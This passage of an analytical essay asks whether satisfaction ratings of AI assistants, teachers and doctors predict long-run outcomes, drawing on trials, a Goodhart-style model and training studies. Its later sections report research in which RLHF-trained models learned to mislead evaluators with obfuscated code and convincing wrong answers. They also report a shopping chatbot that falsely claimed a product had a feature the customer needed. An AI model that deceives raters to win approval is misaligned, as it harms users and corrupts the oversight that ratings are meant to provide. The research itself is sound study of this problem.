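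Personalisation changed neither the ratings nor the regret measure, but this is weak evidence that ratings track regret. If two assistants are equally useful and people equally regret using them, a rating that tracks regret well and one that doesn't track it at all would both show no difference. Five days is also a short time to come to regret a decision about a relationship. If the chatbot persuaded someone on Wednesday to confront her sister, she may not know by Friday whether that was wise.

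One outcome outside the conversations did change, which was whom participants felt comfortable asking for advice. After the five days, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in the group without personalisation and in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but not in the group whose chatbot used questionnaire profiles. They suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend.

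This decline in comfort with asking people for help fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding about social satisfaction, and it again appeared while people were rating the chatbot increasingly highly. But every group used a chatbot, so the chatbot may not be the cause. Five days of thinking about strained relationships might by themselves make someone less keen to ask friends for help. Whether the decline is a loss also depends partly on whom people would have asked, since an acquaintance who repeats everything she hears is a poor adviser.

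### An app that seems to help

The trial with the most encouraging results tested Flourish, an app designed specifically to improve well-being. The app combines a chatbot with short exercises, such as writing in a journal or thanking a friend, and encourages people to spend time with others. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave it to about half of 486 students at three US colleges for six weeks, while the other half stayed on a waiting list.

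By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging increased. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships) declined in the control group during the term but held steady in the app group. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

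Two of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board. A third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. These ties are a good reason to want an independent trial, though they don't make the results wrong.

The design also leaves room for other explanations. Students on a waiting list know they aren't getting anything, and students with a new app may expect to feel better. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The evidence for the individual benefits is fairly weak. For the six main measures that improved relative to the control group, the paper's table gives p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six outcomes, although the fact that all six moved in the same direction is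 some evidence of a benefit.

Flourish could be a counterexample to the worry that people like AI that does little for them. The students seem to have liked it. When asked afterwards what using it was like, 58% mentioned, unprompted, that their overall well-being had improved. They also used it on 3.5 days a week on average, though the researchers had asked for only two. But the spread around that average was almost as large as it could be on a scale from zero to seven days. If that figure is right, nearly all the students used the app either daily or hardly at all, and very few were close to the average.

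The trial shows that a chatbot people use willingly can also help them somewhat, but not that ratings could have identified it as helpful. To show that, the researchers would have needed to compare Flourish with another app, collect early ratings of both, and see whether the better-rated one also helped the students more. Cachia and colleagues also don't report that the students who liked the app most in week one improved most by week six. The students gave their open comments at the end, when those who felt better had an obvious reason to praise the app.

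### Who stayed to the end?

If people who dislike an AI system drop out, the remaining ratings will look better than they should. Most of these trials kept the great majority of their participants.

| Trial | Length | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | 1,996 | 1,820 (91%) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | 1,364 | 84% of the AI groups, 90% of the group without AI |
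| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, then a follow-up after two to three weeks | 2,302 | 2,190 (95%) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | 1,107 | 999 (90%) |
| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks | 486 | About 348 (72%) |

The Flourish figure is an estimate of how many students took part in the final comparison of positive feelings, based on the statistics for that comparison. In the other four trials, the researchers found no sign that people left one version of the AI more often than another, so dropouts are unlikely to have created the differences between groups. Dropouts could still have distorted trends over time, particularly in the personalisation trial, which analysed only people who completed all five days. The 10% who left may have included people who found the chatbot less useful each day.

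The researchers paid people to take part in those four trials, which gives the trial data an advantage over data from a commercial product. A company whose bored users leave might never notice the habituation that Kirk and colleagues observed.

Payment also makes the trials less like ordinary life. Participants had to continue even if they would rather have stopped, and they used the AI for a modest, assigned amount of time. Even if ten minutes each weekday has no measurable effect on loneliness, a lonely person who talks to a companion app for three hours every night may fare differently. The trials also end too early to show how big decisions, such as opening a café, turn out.

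### Would the ratings have predicted who did well?

The flat well-being results are averages, so they can't show whether ratings predict who benefits. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people get encouragement from an assistant. It helps 500 of them, who each gain one unit of well-being, and misleads the other 500, who each lose one, so the average effect is zero. If the first 500 had rated the assistant 80 out of 100 and the others had rated it 40, the ratings would have predicted perfectly who would benefit. If everyone had rated it 60, the ratings would have predicted nothing, and the average effect would still be zero.

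Luettgau and colleagues checked whether some people had become substantially worse off. In each group, about 6% to 8% of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or got noticeably worse, and the rates hardly differed between groups. This is evidence against a hidden cluster of serious harm among the people who discussed their problems, but there could easily still be smaller gains and losses that cancel out.

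The outcome measured can also be too broad to show a benefit. Good advice about a lease could save someone thousands of pounds without changing her answers to a loneliness questionnaire. Well-being scores in the Luettgau trial were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between time points. Many other things keep a person's well-being roughly where it was, which makes it hard for one conversation to change it.

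The flat results still matter when a developer has to choose between systems. Statisticians distinguish the individual-level association, which is how well a person's early rating predicts her own later outcome, from the trial-level association, which is how well the difference in ratings between two systems predicts the difference in their outcomes. Kirk and colleagues provide evidence about the trial-level association: the friendly and formal versions differed clearly in how engaging they were, but there was almost no difference in emotional health. Choosing the more engaging of these two versions would not have improved people's emotional health. But this is a single comparison, and a measure that fails to separate two versions of one model might still separate a good adviser from a terrible one.

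For the individual-level association, we would want to know whether the people who gave high ratings in the first week were better off in the last. None of the five papers reports this among its main results. Several come near it:

- In the Luettgau trial, early intentions predicted who followed the advice, but the researchers didn't report whether early ratings predicted later well-being.
- In the Kirk trial, people who were sadder to lose the AI were also more interested in AI companionship afterwards. This links wanting to more wanting, and leaves open whether either was good for them.
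- In the Ibrahim trial, higher helpfulness ratings statistically accounted for about half of the sycophantic version's effect on people's preference for taking problems to the AI rather than to friends or family. Feeling understood by the AI, which is also close to a rating, did not by itself account for the drop in social satisfaction.

The third result suggests that helpfulness ratings might predict how much people will rely on an assistant. That prediction would be useful to a company, but the reliance could be good or bad for the user. The researchers randomised the version of the AI, not how helpful people found it, so something else could explain both the ratings and the reliance. For example, someone who gets on badly with her family might rate any sympathetic chatbot highly and also prefer it to her relatives.

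A correlation between early ratings and later well-being would have a similar weakness. Cheerful people may rate everything higher, and because well-being is so stable, they will probably still be cheerful three weeks later. Their ratings would then predict their well-being even if the assistant had done nothing for them. A fairer test would compare people who started with the same level of well-being and check whether those who rated the assistant more highly improved more. Kirk and colleagues collected the data for this test: ratings from the first conversation and health scores from before and after the month. Ibrahim and colleagues have put their data online, so others could try a version of the test on social satisfaction.

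## Where results can be measured, do satisfaction ratings predict them?

Well-being is an awkward outcome to test ratings against, because the person who gave the rating usually reports it too. Exam marks, deaths and hours of work don't depend on the rater's opinion. Universities and hospitals have long collected satisfaction scores, and researchers have compared some of them with later outcomes. Other researchers have run similar checks on people who work with AI tools.

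### Professors and the next course

At most universities students choose their professors, so a popular professor's students may do well later simply because able students signed up for the class. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using records on 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigned students at random to small sections of compulsory courses. Every section of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and each professor marked one question for all the students, so a lenient professor couldn't raise the marks of his own class. Afterwards every student, including those who planned to major in the humanities, had to take courses that build on calculus, such as mechanics and aeronautics.

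Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse each calculus professor's students did than their backgrounds predicted, in calculus and in the later courses. They compared both estimates with the average evaluation students gave the professor.

Professors with higher evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. The rank correlation between evaluations and results, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and -1 when one reverses the other, was 0.36 for calculus and -0.31 for later courses. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth on evaluations. Asking students how much they had learned didn't help, because their answers followed the same pattern as their overall course ratings.

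Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so some may have spent more time on what it would test. Their students would then have got good marks and had reason to feel well taught. Carrell and West also mention the more cynical possibility that students with disappointing calculus marks worked harder afterwards to make up for them. In that case, later results would be a weaker measure of how well the professors taught.

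The negative correlation is also less secure than it looks. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by calculus results and again by later results, the two rankings had a correlation of -0.68. But the statistical model behind those rankings gives a covariance of -0.0004 between professors' effects on calculus results and on later results, with variances of 0.0028 and 0.0025. This implies a correlation of about -0.15, and the covariance isn't distinguishable from zero. The rankings of individual professors therefore seem to exaggerate the negative relationship, and the -0.31 for evaluations relies on the same rankings. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called evaluations only "poor predictors" of later achievement. It seems safe to conclude that evaluations failed to identify the professors who best prepared students for later courses, but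 less certain that they favoured the worse ones.

The effects on any one student were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students raised their later marks by 0.05 standard deviations. Taking the -0.31 at face value, an academy that assigned calculus only to professors one standard deviation above average on evaluations would lower later marks by about 0.016 standard deviations.

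Ratings can also mispredict results that are measured the same day. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics at Harvard. In one class, half the students listened to a polished lecture while the other half worked on problems in small groups, and in another class the groups swapped. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the problem-solving class, but felt that they had learned less. The researchers think students easily mistake a smooth lecture for their own understanding, and take struggling with a problem as a sign that they don't understand it. For the same reason, an assistant that makes the café asker fill in her own budget could get lower ratings than one that explains budgets smoothly.

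School pupils' ratings have predicted results somewhat better. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, studied about 3,000 American teachers. Teachers whose pupils rated them highly in one class tended to produce larger test-score gains in their other classes. Because the ratings and scores came from different classes, one unusually keen group of pupils could not have produced both. The survey asked pupils about things they could see, such as whether the class stayed busy or wasted time.

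This doesn't really conflict with the Air Force findings. The project mostly compared ratings with test scores from the same school year, and Carrell and West also found a positive correlation between evaluations and results in the course being rated.

### Satisfied patients

The best-known warning about satisfaction scores in medicine is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which followed about 52,000 adults from a US national survey. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, adds that satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to hospital, and had higher spending on prescriptions and on health care overall.

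Doctors might be pleasing patients by agreeing to scans and pills they don't need, much as a sycophantic assistant pleases a user. But satisfaction wasn't randomly assigned, and very ill people may get more attention from their doctors and be more grateful for it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 900 patients are mildly ill and 1% of them die, while 100 are gravely ill and 20% of them die. Half of the mildly ill are satisfied, compared with 80% of the gravely ill. The satisfied group then contains 450 mildly ill and 80 gravely ill patients, and about 3.9% of them die. The dissatisfied group contains 450 mildly ill and 20 gravely ill patients, and about 1.8% of them die. Satisfied patients are about twice as likely to die, even though the care that pleased them did no harm.

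Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' reported health and chronic illnesses, which removes the part of this problem that the survey recorded. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* covers 10,157 adults from later rounds of the same national survey. People with better physical and mental health were more satisfied. Taken alone, that should make satisfied people live longer, so it can't explain Fenton's result. But people with higher medical spending were also more satisfied, and high spending is often a sign of serious illness, which a short health questionnaire can easily understate. Some of the problem might therefore remain after Fenton's adjustment, and the observational data are compatible with care that pleases patients being harmful, harmless or mildly beneficial.

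Studies that compare hospitals tend to be more favourable to ratings. *Elements of patient satisfaction* also reports that Boulding and colleagues linked higher satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, a review, describes a study by Tsai and colleagues of operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. After adjusting for risk, the study found that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Most of the saving came from care after discharge, including fewer readmissions.

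Fenton and colleagues measured the association between each patient's satisfaction and her own later health. A developer needs to compare two assistants, which is more like comparing hospitals. One patient's gratitude or bad temper hardly affects a hospital's average over thousands of ratings, so that average depends more on how the staff behave. Differences between hospitals can still mislead, for example if richer patients are both easier to please and quicker to recover.

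There is also a fairly direct reason why these particular ratings should predict results. Patients know whether anyone explained which pills to take at home, and those who don't know which to take are more likely to return to the hospital. They are much less able to judge whether the surgeon chose the right operation.

### The explanation people preferred

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, studied ratings of a simple system that advises a person who makes the final decision. People looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI recommended an answer each time, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

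Sixty-five of the participants also saw explanations. For half the questions, these listed the main ingredients the system had identified in the photograph, and for the rest they showed four similar meals whose fat content was known. People could see the system's errors in both kinds of explanation if they looked. In one case, the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

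| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Buçinca and colleagues found that most people preferred and trusted the explanation that made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They conclude that preference and trust don't predict how well people perform, and they got the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

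With an AI that is right three times out of four, the figures above give an overall accuracy of about 73% with the ingredient list, which people preferred, and 74% with the similar meals. The researchers found no detectable difference. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the ingredient list would come out slightly ahead once fewer than one recommendation in six was wrong, though this relies on the three-point difference in the third row, which could easily be chance. So people's preference was reasonable on average, but it was a poor guide to the cases where the person's own judgement mattered most. For a decision like signing a lease, those cases could matter more than the average.

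The ratings did reflect a larger improvement. People without AI answered 46% of the questions correctly. AI recommendations alone raised this to 68%, and adding either kind of explanation raised it to 74%. People given explanations also trusted the AI more than those without (3.56 versus 3.17) and rated it more helpful. A developer who used these ratings to decide whether to offer explanations at all would have made the right choice.

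Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that resembles the work of a paid annotator. They told 183 people the true fat content of each meal, showed them an explanation, and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. In this version, 62% said they would prefer to use the system that showed similar meals, whereas most people making their own decisions had preferred the one that listed ingredients. The researchers think effort explains the difference. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, and 61% of them said the ingredient list required more thought. People making their own decisions could glance at an impressive list and accept the recommendation.

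A paid annotator who reads two replies carefully may therefore prefer a different one from a user who skims them. In this experiment, the people who studied the explanations preferred the kind that made errors easier to catch, which supports using paid annotators. But the result comes from one task about food, and careful readers may not prefer what helps hurried ones in other tasks.

### Programmers and their assistants

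Ratings should predict results well in programming, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest had one of several models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models are old now, but the study is one of the few to compare several systems on both ratings and results.

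| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions people accepted while typing | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.2 |

People without AI took about 400 seconds per task, so the first two models saved a useful amount of time, though only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant. No model detectably increased the number of tasks people finished.

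Mozannar and colleagues say that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. With only three models, that claim depends on the two CodeLlama models, because GPT-3.5 came first on speed and on both measures of preference. The larger CodeLlama model came second on speed but last on preference. There is reasonable evidence that it really was faster than the smaller one, at least in the chat window, where people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Choosing by helpfulness ratings would correctly pick the best of the three models, but would favor the smaller CodeLlama model, which saved no time, over the larger one.

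People's comments suggest why they disliked the larger CodeLlama model. Its suggestions often had nothing to do with the surrounding code, and some were in the wrong programming language. In the chat window it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. These faults are irritating and easy to notice, but someone can reject an irrelevant suggestion in a moment, and the longer wait didn't significantly affect results. Each person worked under only one condition, so nobody could see that they were finishing tasks a minute sooner than they would have without the model.

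People also rated chat much more helpful than code completion, although they performed about equally well with both. Among the chat models, GPT-4o got 6.9 out of 10 and GPT-3.5 got 6.3, with no detectable difference in how fast people worked.

Another measure of preference, whether people kept the code they accepted, did better. People often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama lasted longer than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the results for speed. Waiting even a minute filtered out some of the mistaken clicks.

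### Did the AI make me faster?

Professional developers can misjudge an AI tool even after many hours with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

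Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers' predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They had finished hundreds of similar tasks and knew how long those had taken. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had never observed how much time AI saved or added. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting time savings of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

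Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the main tool afterwards. They may have accepted slower work in exchange for easier work, which might be good for them, particularly on a hedonist's view of welfare. If so, their liking for the tool was accurate, though they were mistaken in thinking that it also saved time.

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to developers working on large, complicated projects they knew extremely well. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower) (METR, 2026). The original developers had wrongly believed that the earlier tools sped them up by about 18% too.

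METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true time saving is probably larger than the estimate. Other tests of ratings against results could have the same problem, since the people who like a system most may be the ones who won't give it up for an experiment.

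The size of a self-reported benefit also depends on the question. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. It asked everyone about value in three ways. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people might use AI for work that matters little. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week when the project hardly needed one.

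METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more careful, or may have led them to overcorrect. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the finished work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample came largely from METR's contacts and from emails that about 2% of recipients answered, so the medians may not apply to technical workers in general.

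Someone can also be right about her own gains from a tool that makes more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The records don't come from a randomised trial, so AI may not be responsible for all of this. But when a developer accepts a large block of AI code and someone else reviews it later, her rating of the tool won't include the reviewer's time.

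### After the AI has gone

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics in class and then took an exam without help. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those who had only their notes and textbooks, but scored 17% lower on the exam.

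The students who used the chat window didn't think they had learned less. If asked, they would probably have given many of the practice sessions a thumbs up, and with good reason at the time, because they were getting the answers right. As with the calculus professors, students' success on the current task was a poor guide to how they would do on the next one.

Another group practised with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of handing over answers. They did even better in practice, scoring 127% higher than the group without AI, and did about as well as that group on the exam. So using AI for practice doesn't inevitably lower exam marks. But a student who is stuck may well prefer, and rate more highly, the version that just gives the answer.

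Whether a lower unaided score is a loss depends on what the person needs to do without help. The woman asking about a café may never have to prepare a tax return without software, and an assistant that does it well helps her even if she learns nothing. But she does need to judge for herself, when she meets a supplier, whether a price is too high.

### When do ratings and results agree?

Delay explains some of the disagreements. Ratings predicted marks reasonably well in the course students had just taken, but badly in later courses. Ratings can be wrong even when the delay is short. The Harvard students took their test at the end of the class and still misjudged which class had taught them more. They rated their learning before seeing any results, so they could judge only by how the class felt.

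Ratings are more accurate when raters have often seen the exact thing they are judging. The METR developers could predict how long a task would take because they had finished many tasks and noticed the time. They couldn't judge the effect of AI because that required comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The same problem limits hindsight ratings. After two years, the café owner will know her exact profits, but she won't know what they would have been if the assistant had sent her to a spreadsheet instead. Waiting longer for individual ratings can't solve this problem, but comparing two groups can.

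METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) made this kind of comparison between two AI models. Participants spent eight hours making the same piece of software run faster, each using a randomly assigned model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design also avoids the problem of developers holding tasks back, since everyone has AI and nobody chooses what to work on. If a trial like this also collected early ratings, researchers could check directly whether the model people preferred was the one that helped them make more progress.

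The size of a difference between two systems does not by itself determine whether people notice it. Buçinca's participants noticed that explanations were better than no explanations, a difference of six percentage points in accuracy. The programmers failed to notice a difference of more than a minute per task between the two CodeLlama models, because all they could see was that the replies were slow and irrelevant. Ratings seem to be most trustworthy when the qualities people notice also produce the result, as with a nurse who explains the pills clearly. They are much less trustworthy when a system can be irritating but useful, or pleasant but useless.

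Ratings averaged over many people tend to predict measured results better than single ratings do, at least in hospitals and schools. This is encouraging for developers who want to compare systems. But averaging can't remove errors that most raters share, and the Harvard students, the calculus students and the METR developers mostly erred in the same direction as their peers.

What people keep may be a better sign than what they say they like. Programmers deleted some code less than a minute after accepting it, and the code they kept better indicated which model saved time. For the café asker, the equivalent might be whether she still opens her budget a month after the assistant helped her make it. This sign is imperfect, because people also keep bad code and bad budgets, and the METR developers kept using a tool that slowed them down.

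## What changes when a system is trained on the ratings?

Professors may try to please their students, but developers retrain AI assistants every few months specifically to get higher ratings. So even if ratings predict long-run welfare well among an assistant's current answers, they may predict it badly among the answers it gives after training on those ratings.

### Picking the highest-rated reply

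Suppose an assistant can write many different replies to the woman asking about the café, and each reply's rating R is the sum of two parts:

R = W + S

W is the reply's long-run benefit to her, and S is its momentary appeal, meaning how pleasant or impressive it is to read. Suppose W and S are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then R has a variance of 2 and a covariance with W of 1, so the correlation between R and W is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A developer who found this correlation between ratings and later outcomes would have good reason to be pleased.

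Now the assistant writes 16 replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply's rating is about 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 above average. Half of that comes from W and half from S. She gets a much better reply than usual, but the improvement is only half as large as the increase in rating.

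This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. The rating overstates the improvement, but choosing by it still helps her.

It can also do harm. Suppose that replies differ more in appeal, so that S has a standard deviation of 2, and that the most appealing replies tend to be the ones that leave out the rent, so that S and W have a correlation of -0.6. Their covariance is -0.6 × 1 × 2 = -1.2, and:

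variance of R = 1 + 4 - 2 × 1.2 = 2.6

covariance of R and W = 1 - 1.2 = -0.2

correlation of R and W = -0.2/√2.6 ≈ -0.12

Choosing higher-rated replies now makes her slightly worse off. The table shows the average result when the developer keeps the best-rated of 16 replies.

| Appeal (S) | Correlation of R and W | Change in rating | Change in appeal | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent of W | 0.71 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
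| Standard deviation 2, independent of W | 0.45 | +3.95 | +3.16 | +0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation with W of -0.6 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation with W of -0.6 | -0.12 | +2.85 | +3.07 | -0.22 |

Ratings rise more in the last row than in the first, so a developer who looked only at ratings would think the harmful selection had gone better. Neither change to S alone reverses the result. In this model, choosing by rating lowers W only if the correlation between W and S is below −SD(W)/SD(S), where SD is the standard deviation. That threshold is −0.5 in the last row. Choosing by rating can't lower W if appeal varies no more than benefit does.

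I chose the numbers to show what is possible, and the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that raters add benefit and appeal with equal weight, and that somebody has already chosen a standard of welfare, so W can be a single number. It also assumes bell curves, and without them the very highest-rated replies could behave differently from the rest.

Choosing among a fixed set of replies wouldn't turn the first row into the last. The replies, or the way the developer scores them, would have to change. The replies could change because the developer checked the ratings on requests for recipes and then relied on them for advice about careers. Training could also produce kinds of answer that were absent from the check, such as invented statistics. The scoring would change if the developer gave appeal more weight in the reward, and doubling the weight on S has the same effect as doubling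 its standard deviation.

### More approval, no more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks where they could measure correctness: answering two-choice questions about long passages and writing short programs. They trained small models with reinforcement learning, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

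| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model fitted to Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

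Correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, people ended up misjudging 58.5% of answers to the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The programming reward was a fairer target than it may look, because Wen and colleagues based it on how people really checked programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at 0.49, so approval did contain information about correctness. Even so, training raised approval without making the programs more correct.

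In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its nested loops were so hard to follow that the evaluators had to rely on those tests. The earlier model's program was clearly divided into parts, so its mistake was easy to find. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

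Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from rewarding what people approve of after a few minutes, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. These are old models with about 7 billion parameters, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

### Foresight and hindsight

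The programming students could have found the bugs if they had unlimited time. But someone rating a reply about a café has to predict how the café will turn out, and the reply can influence her prediction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two ways to value a conversation that make this problem precise. Both start from the utility of what happens after it:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does, r is how good that is for her, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. Nobody knows U in advance, so we average it over the situations she might be in. The *foresight value* averages over the situations she believes are likely after the conversation, and the *hindsight value* over those that a separate model of the world predicts.

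An assistant can raise the foresight value by helping her choose well or by making her expect too much from whatever she chooses. Only helping her choose well raises the hindsight value, provided that the model predicting the outcome never sees the conversation. If the assistant tells her that the café can't fail, she may expect more profit, but that model's forecast for the café stays the same.

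Liang and colleagues turned this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. A customer talks to a shop's chatbot, decides what to buy, and sees a simulated outcome before judging the service. In the ordinary version, which represents RLHF, the customer judges the service straight after the conversation.

They also needed a score for how well the customer had really done:

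- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that lacks a required feature scores -1.
- Buying something suitable scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the product list. Television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. B costs $1,010, but the list doesn't give its resolution. Buying C scores 1438/1438 = 1, and buying A scores 1438/1860, or 0.77. If B turns out not to have 8K, buying it scores -1.

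The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, so the customer bought B. She had good reason to be satisfied, because she thought she had found the cheapest suitable television. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

The score is simple and clear, but it covers only part of what matters to a shopper. An unsuitable $500 television scores the same as an unsuitable $1,900 one, and someone who didn't need a television at all can still score 1.

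### What happened in training

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the training feedback rather than people. It played the customer, simulated the outcomes, and chose which of two shops gave better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and kept 1,000 of them for validation.

During training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their utility fell below zero. When the feedback was given with hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. The table gives the final results for one of the assistants, Llama-2-7B, trained either with a reward model or by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the assistant directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

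| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (-1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| Reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Nobody can score below -1, so an average of -0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. A utility of 0.18 is much better, but still not far above the score for buying nothing. The researchers found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

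To check the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is a good sign, but ten matches out of ten are also consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. The majority choice also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

### What happened with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person got a shopping task with a required feature, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

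| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer who compared them on those ratings, as is usual, would have had no reason to choose the one with better outcomes. For this pair, the trial-level association between quick ratings and outcomes was close to zero.

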